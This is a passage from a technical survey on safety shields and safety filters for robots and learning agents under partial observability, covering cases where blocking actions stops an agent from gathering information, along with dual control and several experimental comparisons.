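which contains the actions of every type to which the car assigns at least a threshold probability ε_θ. Hu and colleagues call this restriction the inference hypothesis. It means that before a person does something that only a Segway rider could do, the car must already consider a Segway rider reasonably likely.

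Leaving out the goal and the random disturbances, they compute a safety value

V(z) = min { g(x), max over the car's actions, min over the opponent's actions in Û(z), of V(z′) },

where g(x) is the current safety margin, which is negative after a collision, and z′ is the next pair of physical state and belief. The car is safe from z if V(z) is at least zero. Since z′ includes the updated belief, the calculation covers both what the car can learn from the opponent's next move and what the opponent can do to keep the car uncertain.

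In one simulation, the person alternated between pedestrian and Segway movements to hide their type. The car turned left, and the person moved up to block it. Only a pedestrian can move up, so this move revealed the person's type. The car then turned right and passed safely in front of them.

Hu and colleagues compared this policy with three baselines. One assumes that the most likely type is the true one. Another, which they call contingency, drops every type below the threshold and doesn't plan for dropped types becoming likely again. The third, robust baseline guards against every type at all times. It responds to the person's position, so it isn't fully open-loop, but it doesn't account for what the car may learn about the type.

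Each case had 1,000 trials. The smaller problem has five dimensions and can be solved accurately on a grid. The larger one has 18, including nine possible destinations for the person, and requires neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. In some trials, the opponent broke the inference hypothesis by acting like a type to which the car assigned too low a probability. The table gives the share of trials in which the car hit the person or left the road.

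| Problem and opponent | Most likely type | Contingency | Robust | Deception Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5D, hypothesis holds | 11% | 3.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 5D, hypothesis broken | 16.4% | 3.7% | 0% | 3.3% |
| 18D, hypothesis holds | 40.7% | 31.2% | 22.3% | 5.7% |
| 18D, hypothesis broken | 62.5% | 51.3% | 8.1% | 36.4% |

The five-dimensional results are easier to interpret because errors in the solution affect them little. When the hypothesis held, the Deception Game policy was as safe as the robust policy and finished in 4.73 seconds on average instead of 6.27. When the opponent violated the hypothesis, the Deception Game policy failed in 3.3% of trials, while the robust policy still never failed.

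In the larger problem, the Deception Game policy's failure rate rose from 5.7% to 36.4% when the opponent violated the hypothesis. The robust policy was safer in that case, but it collided or ran out of time in 84.4% of trials. The robust policy's failure rate fell from 22.3% to 8.1% when the opponent had more freedom. This could not happen if both opponents were true worst cases, so the larger experiment measures performance against particular trained opponents. Against a person who walked toward a destination with some random variation, the Deception Game policy failed in 0.5% of trials and the robust policy in 5.2%.

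The car's model of human movement gives every action some positive probability under every type, so no movement ever rules a type out completely. If the threshold ε_θ is zero, the car has to guard against all types forever, and Hu and colleagues confirm that their method then reduces to the robust one. The Deception Game is less restrictive, but also riskier, because its threshold lets the car temporarily ignore unlikely types, which a support shield would never do.

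*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) measures how much safety depends on the inference. The paper reports that a filter based on this approach was safe in 94.3% of trials, against 77.7% for one that ignores beliefs. These figures match the failure rates of 5.7% and 22.3% from 2023, so they aren't independent confirmation. The new evidence comes from 20,000 further trials against a fixed adversarial opponent. The inference failed in 475 of them, meaning the opponent did something outside the range the car had allowed for, and 338 of those trials (71%) ended unsafely. Of the other 19,525 trials, 100 (about 0.5%) ended unsafely.

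Hu therefore trained a classifier to predict, from an encounter's starting situation, whether the inference would hold. If the classifier predicts that it won't, the system hands control to a human driver or a more cautious filter. In a test, the classifier rejected just under 5% of starting situations. Of 20,000 accepted ones, 107 ended in failure, and the inference had gone wrong in 101 of those. The certified safety level rose from 97.34% to 99.21%, but it applies only to this opponent and this mix of starting situations. An opponent that misled the car in a different way could cause more failures.

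### Counting on accuracy but not on content

A shield can also rely on future measurements being accurate without assuming what their values will be. Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, compute safety over a robot's estimate of its state and the uncertainty of that estimate. The uncertainty follows a known equation, so the shield can predict that it will shrink where the sensors work well. But an imagined adversary chooses how far each measurement departs from what the robot expected, up to three standard deviations in the main experiments. The shield allows an action only if the robot can stay safe whichever measurements the adversary picks.

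In one of Paudel and Borquez's experiments, a simulated car measures its position using a beacon and drives away from it, past an obstacle. The measurements get noisier with distance, so the car's route affects how accurately it can measure its position later. With a filter that treated the estimate as the true position, the car collided in 61.3% of 2,000 runs. Adding a constant safety margin large enough for the greatest uncertainty prevented all collisions, but the filter then intervened in 49% of time steps. Paudel and Borquez's filter also prevented all collisions and intervened in 29%. It could intervene less near the beacon, where the estimate was good, and more as the uncertainty grew.

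The adversary makes the method cautious when sensors are poor. In a pursuit problem with deliberately large sensor noise, the filter reduced the collision rate from 25–31% to 0.1–2.5%, but it intervened at some point in 91–100% of runs. The guarantee also assumes that the robot's reported uncertainty is correct, which fails if a sensor breaks without the estimator detecting the fault. The guarantee bounds the risk at each moment, at about 1.1% in this experiment. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) points out that such a bound doesn't limit the risk over a whole mission, because the chance of at least one accident grows with the mission's length.

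## What happens when the shield blocks the action that would reveal the state?

A shield can rely on later observations only if it lets the agent make them. In the two-door example, looking is harmless and the shield always allows it. Other ways of gathering information carry risks. Carr and colleagues give the example of switching on a light, which is useful and safe in most situations but not when gas is leaking.

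Looking from the landing is a sensing action, because it changes only what the robot knows. Switching on the light is a probing action, because it yields information but may also do harm. A support shield never blocks a sensing action from a winning support, but it can block a probing action. The agent may then never learn the fact that would have lifted the block.

### Harmless looks

Suppose the support B is winning and looking leaves every state as it is. If the agent looks and observes z, its new support is

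B_z = { s in B : O(z | s, look) > 0 }.

Looking adds no possible states, and the observation z can only rule some out, so the new support B_z is a subset of B. The policy that wins from B therefore also wins from B_z. Since every support that can follow looking is winning, the shield allows the agent to look, even if the observation gives only partial information about the state.

The same property holds beyond shields. *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (2007) proves it for a broad class of goals in games where a player sees only part of the state. *Antichains for Concurrent Parameterized Games* (2026) uses it for a player who doesn't know how many opponents she faces. If she can win when there might be one, two or three opponents, she can also win when she knows there are at most two. An algorithm needs to store only the largest winning sets, because all their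 subsets are winning too.

The argument assumes that the shield's region contains every subset of each support in it. Suppose the calculation was incomplete, so the region contains {landing-L, landing-R} but not {landing-L}. The shield then blocks looking, because looking might lead to the missing support. The designer can fix this by adding all the subsets to the region, which does not make the shield less safe.

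### Looks that take time or fuel

Looking usually takes time, and other things may move meanwhile. In Evade, the agent can scan the whole grid instead of moving, but the faster pursuer keeps moving during that step. The scan is therefore a probing action. The pursuer's movement can add states to the support before the observation removes others, so the new support need not be a subset of the old one. The agent may learn exactly where the pursuer is but no longer be able to escape. The shield blocks the scan if any possible outcome would leave the agent unable to escape.

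Looking can also use up something the agent needs later. Suppose looking, advancing and going through a door each use one unit of the robot's battery, while waiting uses none. If the specification is reach-avoid and the robot hasn't looked yet, the shield allows the following actions on the landing.

| Units left | Dark doors | Lit doors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | look, wait | look, wait, advance |
| 2 | none | wait, advance |

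If the robot has two units of power and the doors are lit, the shield stops it from looking first, because it would then run out of power at the doors. The robot loses nothing, since it will see the pit when it gets there. If the doors are dark instead, two units aren't enough to both look and reach the goal, so no winning policy exists and the shield has no action to allow.

The first of these two cases is typical of reach-avoid shields. If the shield has the full winning region, it blocks an action only when no winning policy takes it. Every winning support has a winning policy, so the agent can still reach the goal without the blocked action, though the route may be longer. An avoid shield does not guarantee this, because an agent can meet the specification without ever reaching the goal.

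### The loose ledge

Suppose now that the doors are dark, a wall hides them from the landing, and the robot can look only by stepping onto a ledge. With probability 0.001, the ledge is loose and breaks, and the robot falls, which counts as a bad state. Otherwise, the robot sees where the pit is and steps back onto the landing.

The robot now has two unknowns, the side the pit is on and the condition of the ledge, so its support on the landing contains four states. With an avoid specification, the shield treats the robot's three actions as follows.

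- Advancing may bring the robot to the doors without knowing where the pit is, so the shield blocks it.
- Stepping onto the ledge leads to a fall in two of the four states, so the shield blocks that too.
- Waiting is safe in all four states, so the shield allows it. The robot observes the same thing in each of them, and its support stays as it was.

The robot therefore waits forever. If a thousand robots each stepped onto a ledge like this, about one would fall and the rest would learn which door to take. The shield keeps all thousand on the landing. This is correct by the observation-only standard, because every policy that uses the ledge fails with probability 0.001 and no policy can locate the pit without using the ledge.

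More training doesn't change this. The robot never steps onto the ledge, so it never learns what it could have seen from there. The engineer's records don't help either, because they contain no case where a robot stepped onto such a ledge and it held.

If the robots had a harmless way to test the ledge, the shield would stop blocking most of them. Suppose each robot can press on the ledge with a pole from the landing. The ledge wobbles if and only if it is loose, and pressing doesn't change its condition. Pressing is a sensing action, so the shield allows it.

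| What the robot knows | Allowed | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| neither fact | wait, test | ledge, advance |
| the ledge is firm | wait, test, ledge | advance |
| the ledge is firm, and where the pit is | wait, test, ledge, advance | none |
| the ledge is loose | wait, test | ledge, advance |

In 999 cases out of 1,000, the robot can now test the ledge, step onto it, see the pit and go through the right door without risk. This works only if a loose ledge never passes the test and pressing never loosens a firm one. If either can happen, the support still contains "loose" after a passed test, and the shield keeps blocking the ledge.

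With a reach-avoid specification, even a perfect test doesn't help, because a robot whose ledge is loose has no safe way to the goal. The starting support includes that possibility, so it isn't winning, and the shield blocks every action from the start, including the test. The designer would have to add an acceptable outcome for when the ledge is loose, for example by counting a return to the workshop as a second goal. The starting support would then be winning, and the shield would allow the test.

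### Ignorance that preserves itself

On the landing, the shield restricts the robot because the robot lacks information about the ledge, and that restriction keeps it from learning about either the ledge or the pit. The pole starts the reverse process, in which learning one fact allows new actions that may reveal others. Shrinking the support never makes a safe action unsafe, so each fact the agent learns can only add to its allowed actions.

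The agent is trapped if no sequence of allowed actions leads to a support at which the shield allows the informative action. A designer can look for such traps before the agent runs by following the allowed actions through the graph of supports. The remedy is often small, such as a pole or an extra sensor.

Control theorists have studied a related problem since the 1960s. Feldbaum's *Dual control theory. I* (1960) introduced the idea that a controller has two tasks at once. His *On a class of dual control learning systems* (1964) describes dual control as combining trial actions "of a cognitive nature" with directive ones that bring the system to the required state. Bar-Shalom and Tse's *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (1976) says a control has a dual effect if it can affect the estimate of the state as well as the state itself.

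Some systems have no dual effect. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) gives the standard test, which is whether the remaining uncertainty about the state depends on past control actions. Ramadan, Hayajnh and colleagues point out in *Actively Learning Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that this uncertainty doesn't depend on past actions when the system is linear, its parameters are known and the noise is the same everywhere. Blocking an action in such a system loses no information. The uncertainty does depend on past actions if, for example, measurements are worse in some places, as they were for the simulated car that drove away from its beacon.

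Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, work through a small system in which caution prevents learning. The state x changes according to

x′ = a·x + b·u + noise,

where u is the control and the controller wants to keep x near zero. It knows a but not b, the strength of its own effect. Its belief about b has mean μ and variance σ². If the controller minimises the expected cost of the next step alone, it chooses

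u = −a·μ·x / (U + σ² + μ²),

where U is the price of using the control. After it sees the result, its variance becomes

σ²·Q / (u²·σ² + Q),

where Q is the variance of the noise. A large σ² makes u small, and a small u leaves σ² almost unchanged. Take a, μ, x, U and Q all equal to 1. If σ² is 1, then u is −0.33 and the variance falls by 10%. If σ² is 100, then u is about −0.01 and the variance falls by less than 1%. Control theorists call this the turn-off phenomenon.

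Bar-Shalom and Tse simulated an extreme case, a two-step problem in which a constant force pushes the state away from zero. The controller's best estimate of its own effect is zero, because its input could push the state either up or down. Four of the five approximate controllers they compared applied no input in the first step, so they learned nothing about their effect and had no basis for acting in the second. Their average cost over 10,000 runs was 24.10. The fifth controller, which accounted for the value of information, applied an input in the first step, observed the effect and corrected in the second. Its cost was 18.70, and the best possible first input would have reduced that to 17.60.

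In each of the other six problems, at least one of the four controllers outperformed the one that probed deliberately. Bar-Shalom and Tse attribute this mainly to the short horizon and partly to accidental learning, since any input gave the controllers some information about its effect. A shielded agent can also learn by accident if its ordinary movements happen to reveal something, but the robot by the ledge can't because it has no ordinary movements left.

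The comparison with control theory is limited because a support shield doesn't take benefits into account. The four controllers took no action because they calculated no benefit from it, and Klenske and Hennig show that a controller can find the benefit once it plans at least two steps ahead. The shield would block the ledge however valuable the view from it, so even an agent that plans to gather information couldn't go there.

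### When blocking leads the agent to look

A shield can also lead an agent to gather information by blocking its other actions. Carr and colleagues show two moments from a run of Evade on a 6 × 6 grid, where the agent normally sees no farther than two cells. At step 9, the shield blocks the move south, and the agent goes east instead. At step 25, the shield blocks both south and east, and the agent sensibly scans, which reduces the number of places where the pursuer might be. This single run doesn't show how often shielded agents scan or whether they scan more than unshielded ones.

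The two-door example shows the same effect. If a robot on the landing picks at random among looking, waiting and advancing, it looks with probability 1/3 at each step. When the shield blocks advancing, that probability rises to 1/2.

The shield still doesn't require the robot to look, since it also allows waiting. It doesn't reward looking either, because the reward comes from the environment. Suppose the robot gets 10 points at the goal, loses 1 point for each look and loses nothing by waiting. Until it first reaches the goal, all its experience suggests that waiting is better than looking.

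Learning agents can become inactive in this way even without a shield. In Avoid, another of Carr and colleagues' test problems, an agent must cross a grid patrolled by robots and loses one point per step. It learned to stay in a corner that the patrols couldn't reach, where it scored about −100, compared with a best possible score of 991.

If the agent keeps trying every allowed action, which is the fairness condition of Junges and colleagues, a reach-avoid shield ensures that it eventually takes every look it needs to reach the goal, but not within any particular time. Suppose the two-door robot has come to prefer waiting and picks a random allowed action in only one step out of ten. On average, it takes 20 steps to look, 30 more to advance and one to go through the door. If it picks at random in one step out of a hundred, the total rises from 51 steps to 501. In Evade, where episodes could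 last 350 steps, an agent that moved at random reached the goal in only 8% of episodes with the shield and about 1% without it.

Fairness also applies only to allowed actions. A robot by the loose ledge with an avoid shield and no pole is fair even if it waits forever, because waiting is the only action the shield allows.

A fair agent also explores regardless of how much it already knows. The two-door robot, for example, still looks now and then after it has seen the pit. By contrast, *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) derives an optimal controller for a class of linear systems with unknown parameters that explores only when it needs to. It adds a random term to its control while it has too little data, and acts deterministically once it has enough.

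### Learning from smells

In some problems, the agent can get the missing information through safe moves alone. Engesser, Le Marre and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Integration of Epistemic Logic and Reinforcement Learning*, tested a shield in a version of the wumpus world, a classic puzzle in artificial intelligence. An agent starts in the bottom left corner of a 7 × 7 grid and must reach the top right corner. Two monsters called wumpuses sit in cells unknown to the agent, and entering either cell is fatal. The wumpuses never move, and the agent can smell them from any adjacent cell.

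The agent records whether each cell it visits smells. It also knows how many wumpuses there are and how their smell spreads. Before each move, a logic program checks whether these facts imply that the next cell is free, and the shield allows the move only if they do. Because standing still is always safe here, this check has the same effect as a support shield with an avoid specification.

A short walk shows how smells let the agent enter new cells. The notation (2, 1) means the second column from the left and the bottom row.

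1. The agent smells nothing at (1, 1), so (2, 1) and (1, 2) are free.
2. It moves to (2, 1) and smells nothing there either, so (2, 2) and (3, 1) are free.
3. It moves up to (2, 2) and notices a smell. A wumpus must be at (3, 2) or (2, 3), and the shield blocks both.
4. It goes back to (2, 1) and on to (3, 1), where it smells nothing. So (3, 2) is free, and the wumpus is at (2, 3).

The shield blocked the agent from entering (3, 2) two moves earlier but now allows it. Each move changed both the agent's position and its knowledge (the dual effect), without any separate sensing action. Because the wumpuses don't move, what the agent learns never goes out of date.

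Engesser and colleagues trained agents with and without the shield, ten times for each version. To encourage the agent to move around, some versions also gave it a bonus of 0.01 whenever it noticed a smell in a new cell, compared with 1 point for reaching the goal and −1 for dying. At regular intervals during training, the researchers tested the current policy on 100 separate starting positions.

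Shielded agents never died, but they took more steps to reach the goal. They also had the best score, measured as the share of successful runs minus the share of fatal ones. Without the shield, the smell bonus increased successes and reduced deaths, though by less than the shield did. Agents with both the shield and the bonus scored slightly lower than agents with the shield alone, but reached the goal in slightly fewer steps. Even a small reward for information can make a shielded agent somewhat quicker, which fits the fact that the shield gives the agent no reason to explore.

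The same grid contains traps like the loose ledge. If the agent notices a smell at the start, a wumpus may be in either of the two neighboring cells, so the shield blocks both and the agent never leaves its corner. There are 1,081 ways to place the two wumpuses, and 91 of them (8.4%) lead to this situation. In 90 of those 91, one of the two cells is free.

These blocks don't lower the agent's score. An agent that guessed would enter a wumpus's cell in slightly more than half of the 91 cases, so even if it reached the goal after every safe guess, it would do no better on average than one that stayed put. The shield's good result depends partly on these odds. Where the blocked move is almost always harmless, as on a ledge that holds 999 times out of 1,000, an agent that stays put gives up far more.

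## How can information gathering be built into a safe controller?

A shield gives an agent no reason to gather information, so a designer who wants the agent to do so when it matters has to plan for it when choosing the controller or the sensors.

### Sensing only when the next move is unclear

Fu and Topcu's method alternates between acting and sensing. They model the task as a game in which the robot and its environment take turns, and the environment may work against the robot. The specification can require the robot to keep returning to certain states forever. The method has four steps.

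1. Before the run, solve the game as if the robot could see everything. The solution consists of a set of winning states and a strategy that suggests one action for each of them.
2. During the run, collect the actions that the strategy suggests for the states in the current support.
3. Check that each of these actions is allowed in every state in the support, which means that it leads to a winning state whichever state is the true one. If so, pick one of them at random, with equal probabilities, and take it.
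4. If the check fails, query the sensors until the support is small enough for it to succeed.

Write S(s) for the action that the strategy suggests in state s, and T(s), as before, for the actions that a true-state shield allows there. The robot may act from support B if

{ S(s) : s in B } ⊆ ⋂ T(s), with the intersection over all s in B.

The right-hand side is the intersection rule.

Each sensor query tells the robot whether some statement about the state is true, which splits the support in two. To choose its queries, the robot builds a tree with the current support at the root. Each query that could split a support adds two branches, one for each answer. A branch ends when the check succeeds or no query can split the support. The robot then works backward from the supports where the check succeeds, looking for a query whose answers both lead to success. The resulting plan needs the fewest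 queries in the worst case.

Suppose the doors in the two-door example are dark, but the robot carries a lamp that it can switch on when it reaches them. On the landing, the robot's strategy is to advance in both possible states, and advancing is allowed in both, so it advances without looking. At the doors, its strategy is to go right in one state and left in the other, and neither move is allowed in both. So the robot switches on the lamp, sees the pit and takes the other door.

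Fu and Topcu prove that if the robot starts in a winning state, it meets its specification with probability one under two conditions on the sensors. A query must change only what the robot knows, and whenever the check fails during the run, the tree must contain a plan that leads to success.

The proof sorts the winning states by how many moves they are from the states that the robot has to keep visiting. The action suggested for the true state always brings the robot closer, whatever the environment does. The robot doesn't know which suggested action that is, but it has some chance of picking it. A wrong pick may take the robot farther away but keeps it among the winning states, so it can try again. It eventually makes enough right picks in a row, but this may take a very long time. If the strategy suggests three actions at every step and the robot needs ten right picks, the proof guarantees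 only a 1 in 59,049 chance of success for each attempt.

The proof depends on queries being harmless. They shrink the support, which leaves fewer suggested actions to check and makes each one easier to allow. If the queries narrow the support to a single state, the check always succeeds, so sensors that can identify the state exactly are enough. The robot can also make several queries before it moves, because the environment stays still between them. If the environment changed between queries, as it does in Evade when the pursuer moves during a scan, the tree would no longer predict what the queries achieve.

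Fu and Topcu tested the method on a version of the wumpus world in which a single wumpus moves within part of a 7 × 7 grid. The robot has to visit three regions in order, repeatedly, without meeting the wumpus. It can't see the wumpus, but it can query any cell for a stench, which tells it whether the wumpus is in that cell or next to it. Without queries, no strategy achieves the task with probability one. In a run of 1,000 steps, counting queries and the moves of both sides, the robot made 14 visits to the states it has to keep revisiting. The support held at most 43 possible positions for the wumpus. Even then, the robot doesn't need a query as long as the wumpus can't reach it within the next few moves.

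Setting up the game took 40 seconds, solving it took less than 14 seconds, and each decision during the run took under a millisecond on average. A calculation over supports might have had to handle 2⁴³ − 1, or about 8.8 × 10¹², sets of wumpus positions for each position of the robot. The experiment is a single run with perfect sensors, and Fu and Topcu leave noisy and delayed sensors to later work.

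Fu and Topcu (2016) returned to the subject in a journal article, *Synthesis of Joint Control and Active Sensing Strategies Under Temporal Logic Constraints*. *Qualitative Planning in Imperfect Information Games with Active Sensing* (2022) solves a larger game whose states combine the true state with the controller's support, instead of taking the shortcut of solving the game as if the state were visible. It also allows for an attacker who interferes with the sensors. The resulting strategy wins with probability one, but the number of supports can again grow exponentially.

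### Finding out which sensor is missing

A robot that lacks the right sensors can't use Fu and Topcu's method. *Abstractions and sensor design in partial-information, reactive controller synthesis* (Fu, Dimitrova and Topcu, 2014) uses failed attempts at computing a controller to work out what the robot needs to observe. The procedure covers only specifications that require the robot to avoid certain states.

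The robot's position is continuous, so the procedure first groups states by predicates, which are yes-or-no statements such as "y is at least 4". It then looks for a safe controller in this simplified game. If there is none, the search produces a counterexample, a strategy the environment can use to force a bad state against any controller. The procedure checks whether the counterexample also works in the original game. If it does, no controller can do the task with the current sensors. Otherwise, the grouping was too coarse, so the procedure adds predicates that rule out the counterexample and tries again.

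If the procedure finds no safe controller, it runs again under the assumption that the robot can observe everything. If there is still no safe controller, better sensors won't help. If there is one, the missing information was the problem, and the predicates that the new controller uses list what the robot should be able to observe. The numbers in these predicates show how precise the sensors have to be.

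Suppose the robot starts at the dark doors without a lamp. In the environment's counterexample, the pit is behind whichever door the robot picks. This works in the original game because the robot observes the same thing at the doors wherever the pit is. If the robot could see everything, it would have a safe controller that needs only the predicate "the pit is on the left". The designer should therefore add a sensor that detects which side the pit is on, and need not measure its depth or exact position.

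Fu and colleagues tried the procedure on a robot in two rooms with two moving obstacles. The robot moves sideways by exactly 2 units, and up or down by anything from 1 to 1.5 units. In the first case, the robot gets a reading of its vertical position only every other step. The procedure started with 11 predicates and found a safe controller after 17 rounds and 5.8 minutes, ending with 45 predicates and 2,516 states. The numbers in the predicates had at most one decimal place, so a sensor that measures reliably to one decimal place would be enough. In the second case, the robot also can't see the obstacle in the other room. This took 21 rounds and about 30 minutes, and the final game had 60 predicates and 8,855 states.

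In both cases, the procedure found a controller that works with the limited sensors. The cases therefore show how the procedure determines the precision a task requires, but not how well it identifies a missing sensor. When it does identify one, as at the dark doors, the designer can add that sensor and remove a restriction without accepting any risk. The pole removed a restriction in this way for most of the robots by the loose ledge.

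### A separate controller for reducing uncertainty

A robot with noisy sensors may never be certain of its state, but a designer can still set a target for its uncertainty. *Control in belief space with Temporal Logic specifications* (2016) makes this target part of the task. For example, the robot might have to go to a certain region and reduce the variance of its position estimate below 0.1 m².

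In *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova run three controllers together. One steers the robot toward the goal, one gathers information and one keeps the robot safe. They separate these tasks because safety requires fast corrections, while gathering information helps only over a longer time.

The controllers share a belief made up of thousands of particles, each a guess at the robot's true state. Between measurements, every particle moves as the robot would from that state. After a measurement, the particles that fit it well are more likely to be kept.

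To measure uncertainty, Vahs and colleagues sort the N particles by their distance from the mean and take the distance of particle number

r = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

as a radius. Conformal prediction, a statistical method for turning samples into guaranteed bounds, ensures that the true state lies within this radius with probability at least 1 − δ. This requires the particles and the true state to be independent draws from the same distribution. With 1,000 particles and δ = 0.01, the radius is the distance of particle 991. The robot counts as localised once the radius is no larger than a chosen ε.

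The goal controller treats the mean of the particles as the robot's true position and steers toward the goal. The second controller adjusts this command so that the robot also gathers information. It uses a belief control Lyapunov function W, a number that is positive while the robot is not yet localised and at most zero once it is. For every belief b that is not yet localised, some command must make W fall on average, so that

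E[W(b′)] ≤ c · W(b), for some c between 0 and 1,

where b′ is the next belief. Of the commands that satisfy this condition, the controller picks the one closest to what the goal controller proposed. The robot can therefore collect information on its way to the goal if the route allows it.

Vahs and colleagues learn W by reinforcement learning. The agent loses reward at every step, and loses more when the radius is larger, so the best policy localises the robot quickly. They prove that the negative of the optimal value function (the total reward the agent can expect) satisfies the conditions on W, as long as its values stay below a bound. A trained network only approximates this function. In a small test with two particles, the required decrease held for about 98% of the sampled beliefs, and every simulated run still ended with the robot localised. The designer can change the goal without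 retraining W, but has to retrain it if the environment changes.

The third controller is a safety filter based on a belief control barrier function. It gives every particle a safety margin, which is negative in the unsafe region, and ranks the particles by their lowest margin since the last measurement. It then makes the smallest change to the command that keeps the safest particles out of the unsafe region. With 1,000 particles and δ = 0.01, these are the safest 991, and the filter ignores the other nine, which makes it a kind of threshold shield.

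The filter guarantees that the robot avoids the unsafe region between two measurements with probability at least 1 − δ. This assumes that the filter can always find a suitable command and that a measurement never turns an acceptable belief into an unacceptable one. A support shield doesn't need the second assumption, but a filter that allows risk up to a threshold does, because an observation can turn a small risk into a large one.

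Over M measurements, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is (1 − δ)ᴹ. For a ten-second run with five measurements per second and δ = 0.01, this is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. A 99% guarantee for the whole run would require δ to be about 0.0002. Conformal prediction then needs about 5,000 particles, and with that number the filter has to protect every one of them. A strict guarantee for a whole run therefore makes the filter behave more like a support shield.

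Vahs and colleagues ran 100 simulations of each of two problems in which the robot has to move away from the goal to find out its own position. In the first, the robot moves along a line and gets its best measurements at the edge of the unsafe region. In the second, it moves in a plane and measures its distance from an antenna. The table shows how often the robot reached the goal, how often it stayed safe, and how often it did both.

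| Controllers in use | Line: reached | Line: safe | Line: both | Antenna: reached | Antenna: safe | Antenna: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 51% | 100% | 51% | 53% | 37% | 33% |
| Goal and safety | 51% | 100% | 51% | 5% | 98% | 5% |
| Goal and information | 100% | 3% | 3% | 97% | 41% | 40% |
| All three | 99% | 100% | 99% | 95% | 98% | 95% |

In the antenna problem, adding only the safety filter reduced the success rate from 33% to 5%. The robot was too uncertain of its position to pass the unsafe region safely, and nothing in its controller directed it to gather more information. Adding the information controller raised the success rate to 95% with the same filter and the same safety rate. So most of the drop in success caused by the filter in this problem was due to missing information that the robot could have obtained safely.

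Vahs and colleagues also compared their design with two planners that handle all three aims in one search. The better planner succeeded in 56% of runs on the line, and neither ever reached the goal in the antenna problem. With long time steps, the better planner reached the goal on the line in 90% of runs but stayed safe in only 35%. With steps a tenth as long, it reached the goal in 66% and stayed safe in 79%, which supports the case for running the controllers at different speeds. The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because these planners solve a different problem, maximising expected reward subject to a limit on expected cost.

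### When the informative action is unsafe

In Fu and Topcu's method, only harmless queries count as sensing, so sensing can't conflict with safety. An action that also changes the world counts as an ordinary move and has to pass the same check as any other. But the method never selects such a move to gain information, because its strategy is meant for a robot that already sees everything. For example, it wouldn't send the robot onto the ledge to gather information, even if the robot knew the ledge was firm.

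In the layered design, the safety filter can override any action, so the accepted risk determines how much the robot can learn. Vahs and colleagues show this in a third problem, in which the robot can locate itself only by bumping into walls and its bump sensor is wrong 1% of the time. When the filter required a 99% probability of safety between measurements, the robot was so uncertain at the start that it didn't move at all, so they lowered the requirement to 90%. Over the 50 measurements of a run, this guarantees safety with a probability of only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The robot nevertheless stayed safe in 97% of simulated runs with the more cautious settings of the information controller. The evidence for its safety in this problem therefore comes from the simulations rather than the theorem.

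### Getting stuck

Fu and Topcu's second condition assumes that the robot never gets stuck, but a robot without a lamp gets stuck at the dark doors because it has no query left to make there. It still advances to the doors because the intersection rule does not account for what the robot will know next. The robot could have looked from the landing without penalty, but the method uses a query only when the check fails. A designer could replace the check with a support shield, which would make the robot look first, but would then have to compute the winning supports.

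Fu and colleagues' procedure produces a controller that always has a safe action but may never reach its goal. In their example, the robot is supposed to enter the second room and stay there. They express this by making it an error to leave the room, which doesn't force the robot to enter.

The layered controller can get stuck because its parts have separate guarantees. In one simulation, the robot bumped into the right wall, which left several clusters of particles, some already in the goal region. The goal controller commanded a move northeast. The filter blocked it because it would have taken many particles through the unsafe region, and the robot stood still until time ran out.

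While the robot was stuck, W stopped falling. In the method Vahs and colleagues propose, if W hasn't fallen for more than a second, the robot stops following the goal controller and moves in the direction that reduces W most. This freed the robot in the example, and it reached the goal. Vahs and colleagues don't claim that the method always works, and it can't if the filter also blocks every move that would reduce the uncertainty.

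### When sensing costs time or money

Fu and Topcu minimise the number of queries, which is not always the cheapest plan. Suppose a laser scan costs 5 units and settles a question at once, while two taps on the floor cost 1 unit each and together settle it too. Their method picks the scan because it is a single query. To take prices into account, the robot could instead compute the cost of each support in the tree as

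V(B) = 0 if the check succeeds in B, and otherwise V(B) = min over queries q of [ price(q) + max over answers of V(B′) ],

where B′ is the support after the answer. It would then choose the taps, at a total cost of 2. This affects only which queries the robot makes, so the guarantee of success with probability one still holds.

A limited budget is a bigger change, because the robot can run out of queries. The remaining budget becomes part of the state, like the robot's battery charge, and the robot may have to save a query for later. *Stochastic Games with Sensing Costs* (Ahmadi, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2018) studies games in which an agent should win while using as little of its sensing budget as possible. In an endless task, such as avoiding a moving wumpus, any fixed budget may eventually run out, so the designer has to limit the amount of sensing per round instead.

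If the designer adds a sensor, most of the cost comes before the robot is in use. Fu and colleagues' procedure finds a set of observations sufficient for the task, but it doesn't compare prices, so a different set might be cheaper.

The main drawback of the layered design is that the robot takes longer, because it has to travel to places where it can learn something. One version of the information controller requires W to fall by at least η on average at each measurement until the robot is nearly localised. A smaller η lets the robot put off gathering information until it is closer to the goal. The results for the bump-sensor problem show the benefits and drawbacks of this delay. Path lengths are averages over successful runs.

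| η | Reached the goal | Stayed safe | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 97% | 7.12 m |
| 0.4 | 97% | 88% | 4.22 m |
| 0.1 | 82% | 89% | 3.07 m |

Reducing η from 1 to 0.4 shortened the path by about 40%, but the share of runs in which the robot entered the unsafe region rose from 3% to 12%. At 0.1, the robot often ran out of time. At that value, the theory guarantees only that the robot will be localised within about 800 measurements on average, and each run had 50. Vahs and colleagues suggest that a robot that puts off gathering information relies too much on the learned W, which may overestimate how much the robot can still find out later.

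The design also ran on a real robot that floats on air bearings and detects when it hits a wall. The controller used 8,000 particles and ran its safety filter 50 times per second. In one run, the robot had to pass through a narrow corridor to reach a repair station. It bumped into the top wall after 12 seconds to find its vertical position and cleared the corridor after about 26. It needed a second bump, at about 41 seconds, before its horizontal position was certain enough for it to count as having arrived.

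## Is there a single most permissive safe shield?

A designer whose shield blocks too much may want one that blocks less and is just as safe. Whether one exists depends on how much failure the designer tolerates and on whether the shield observes everything it permits.

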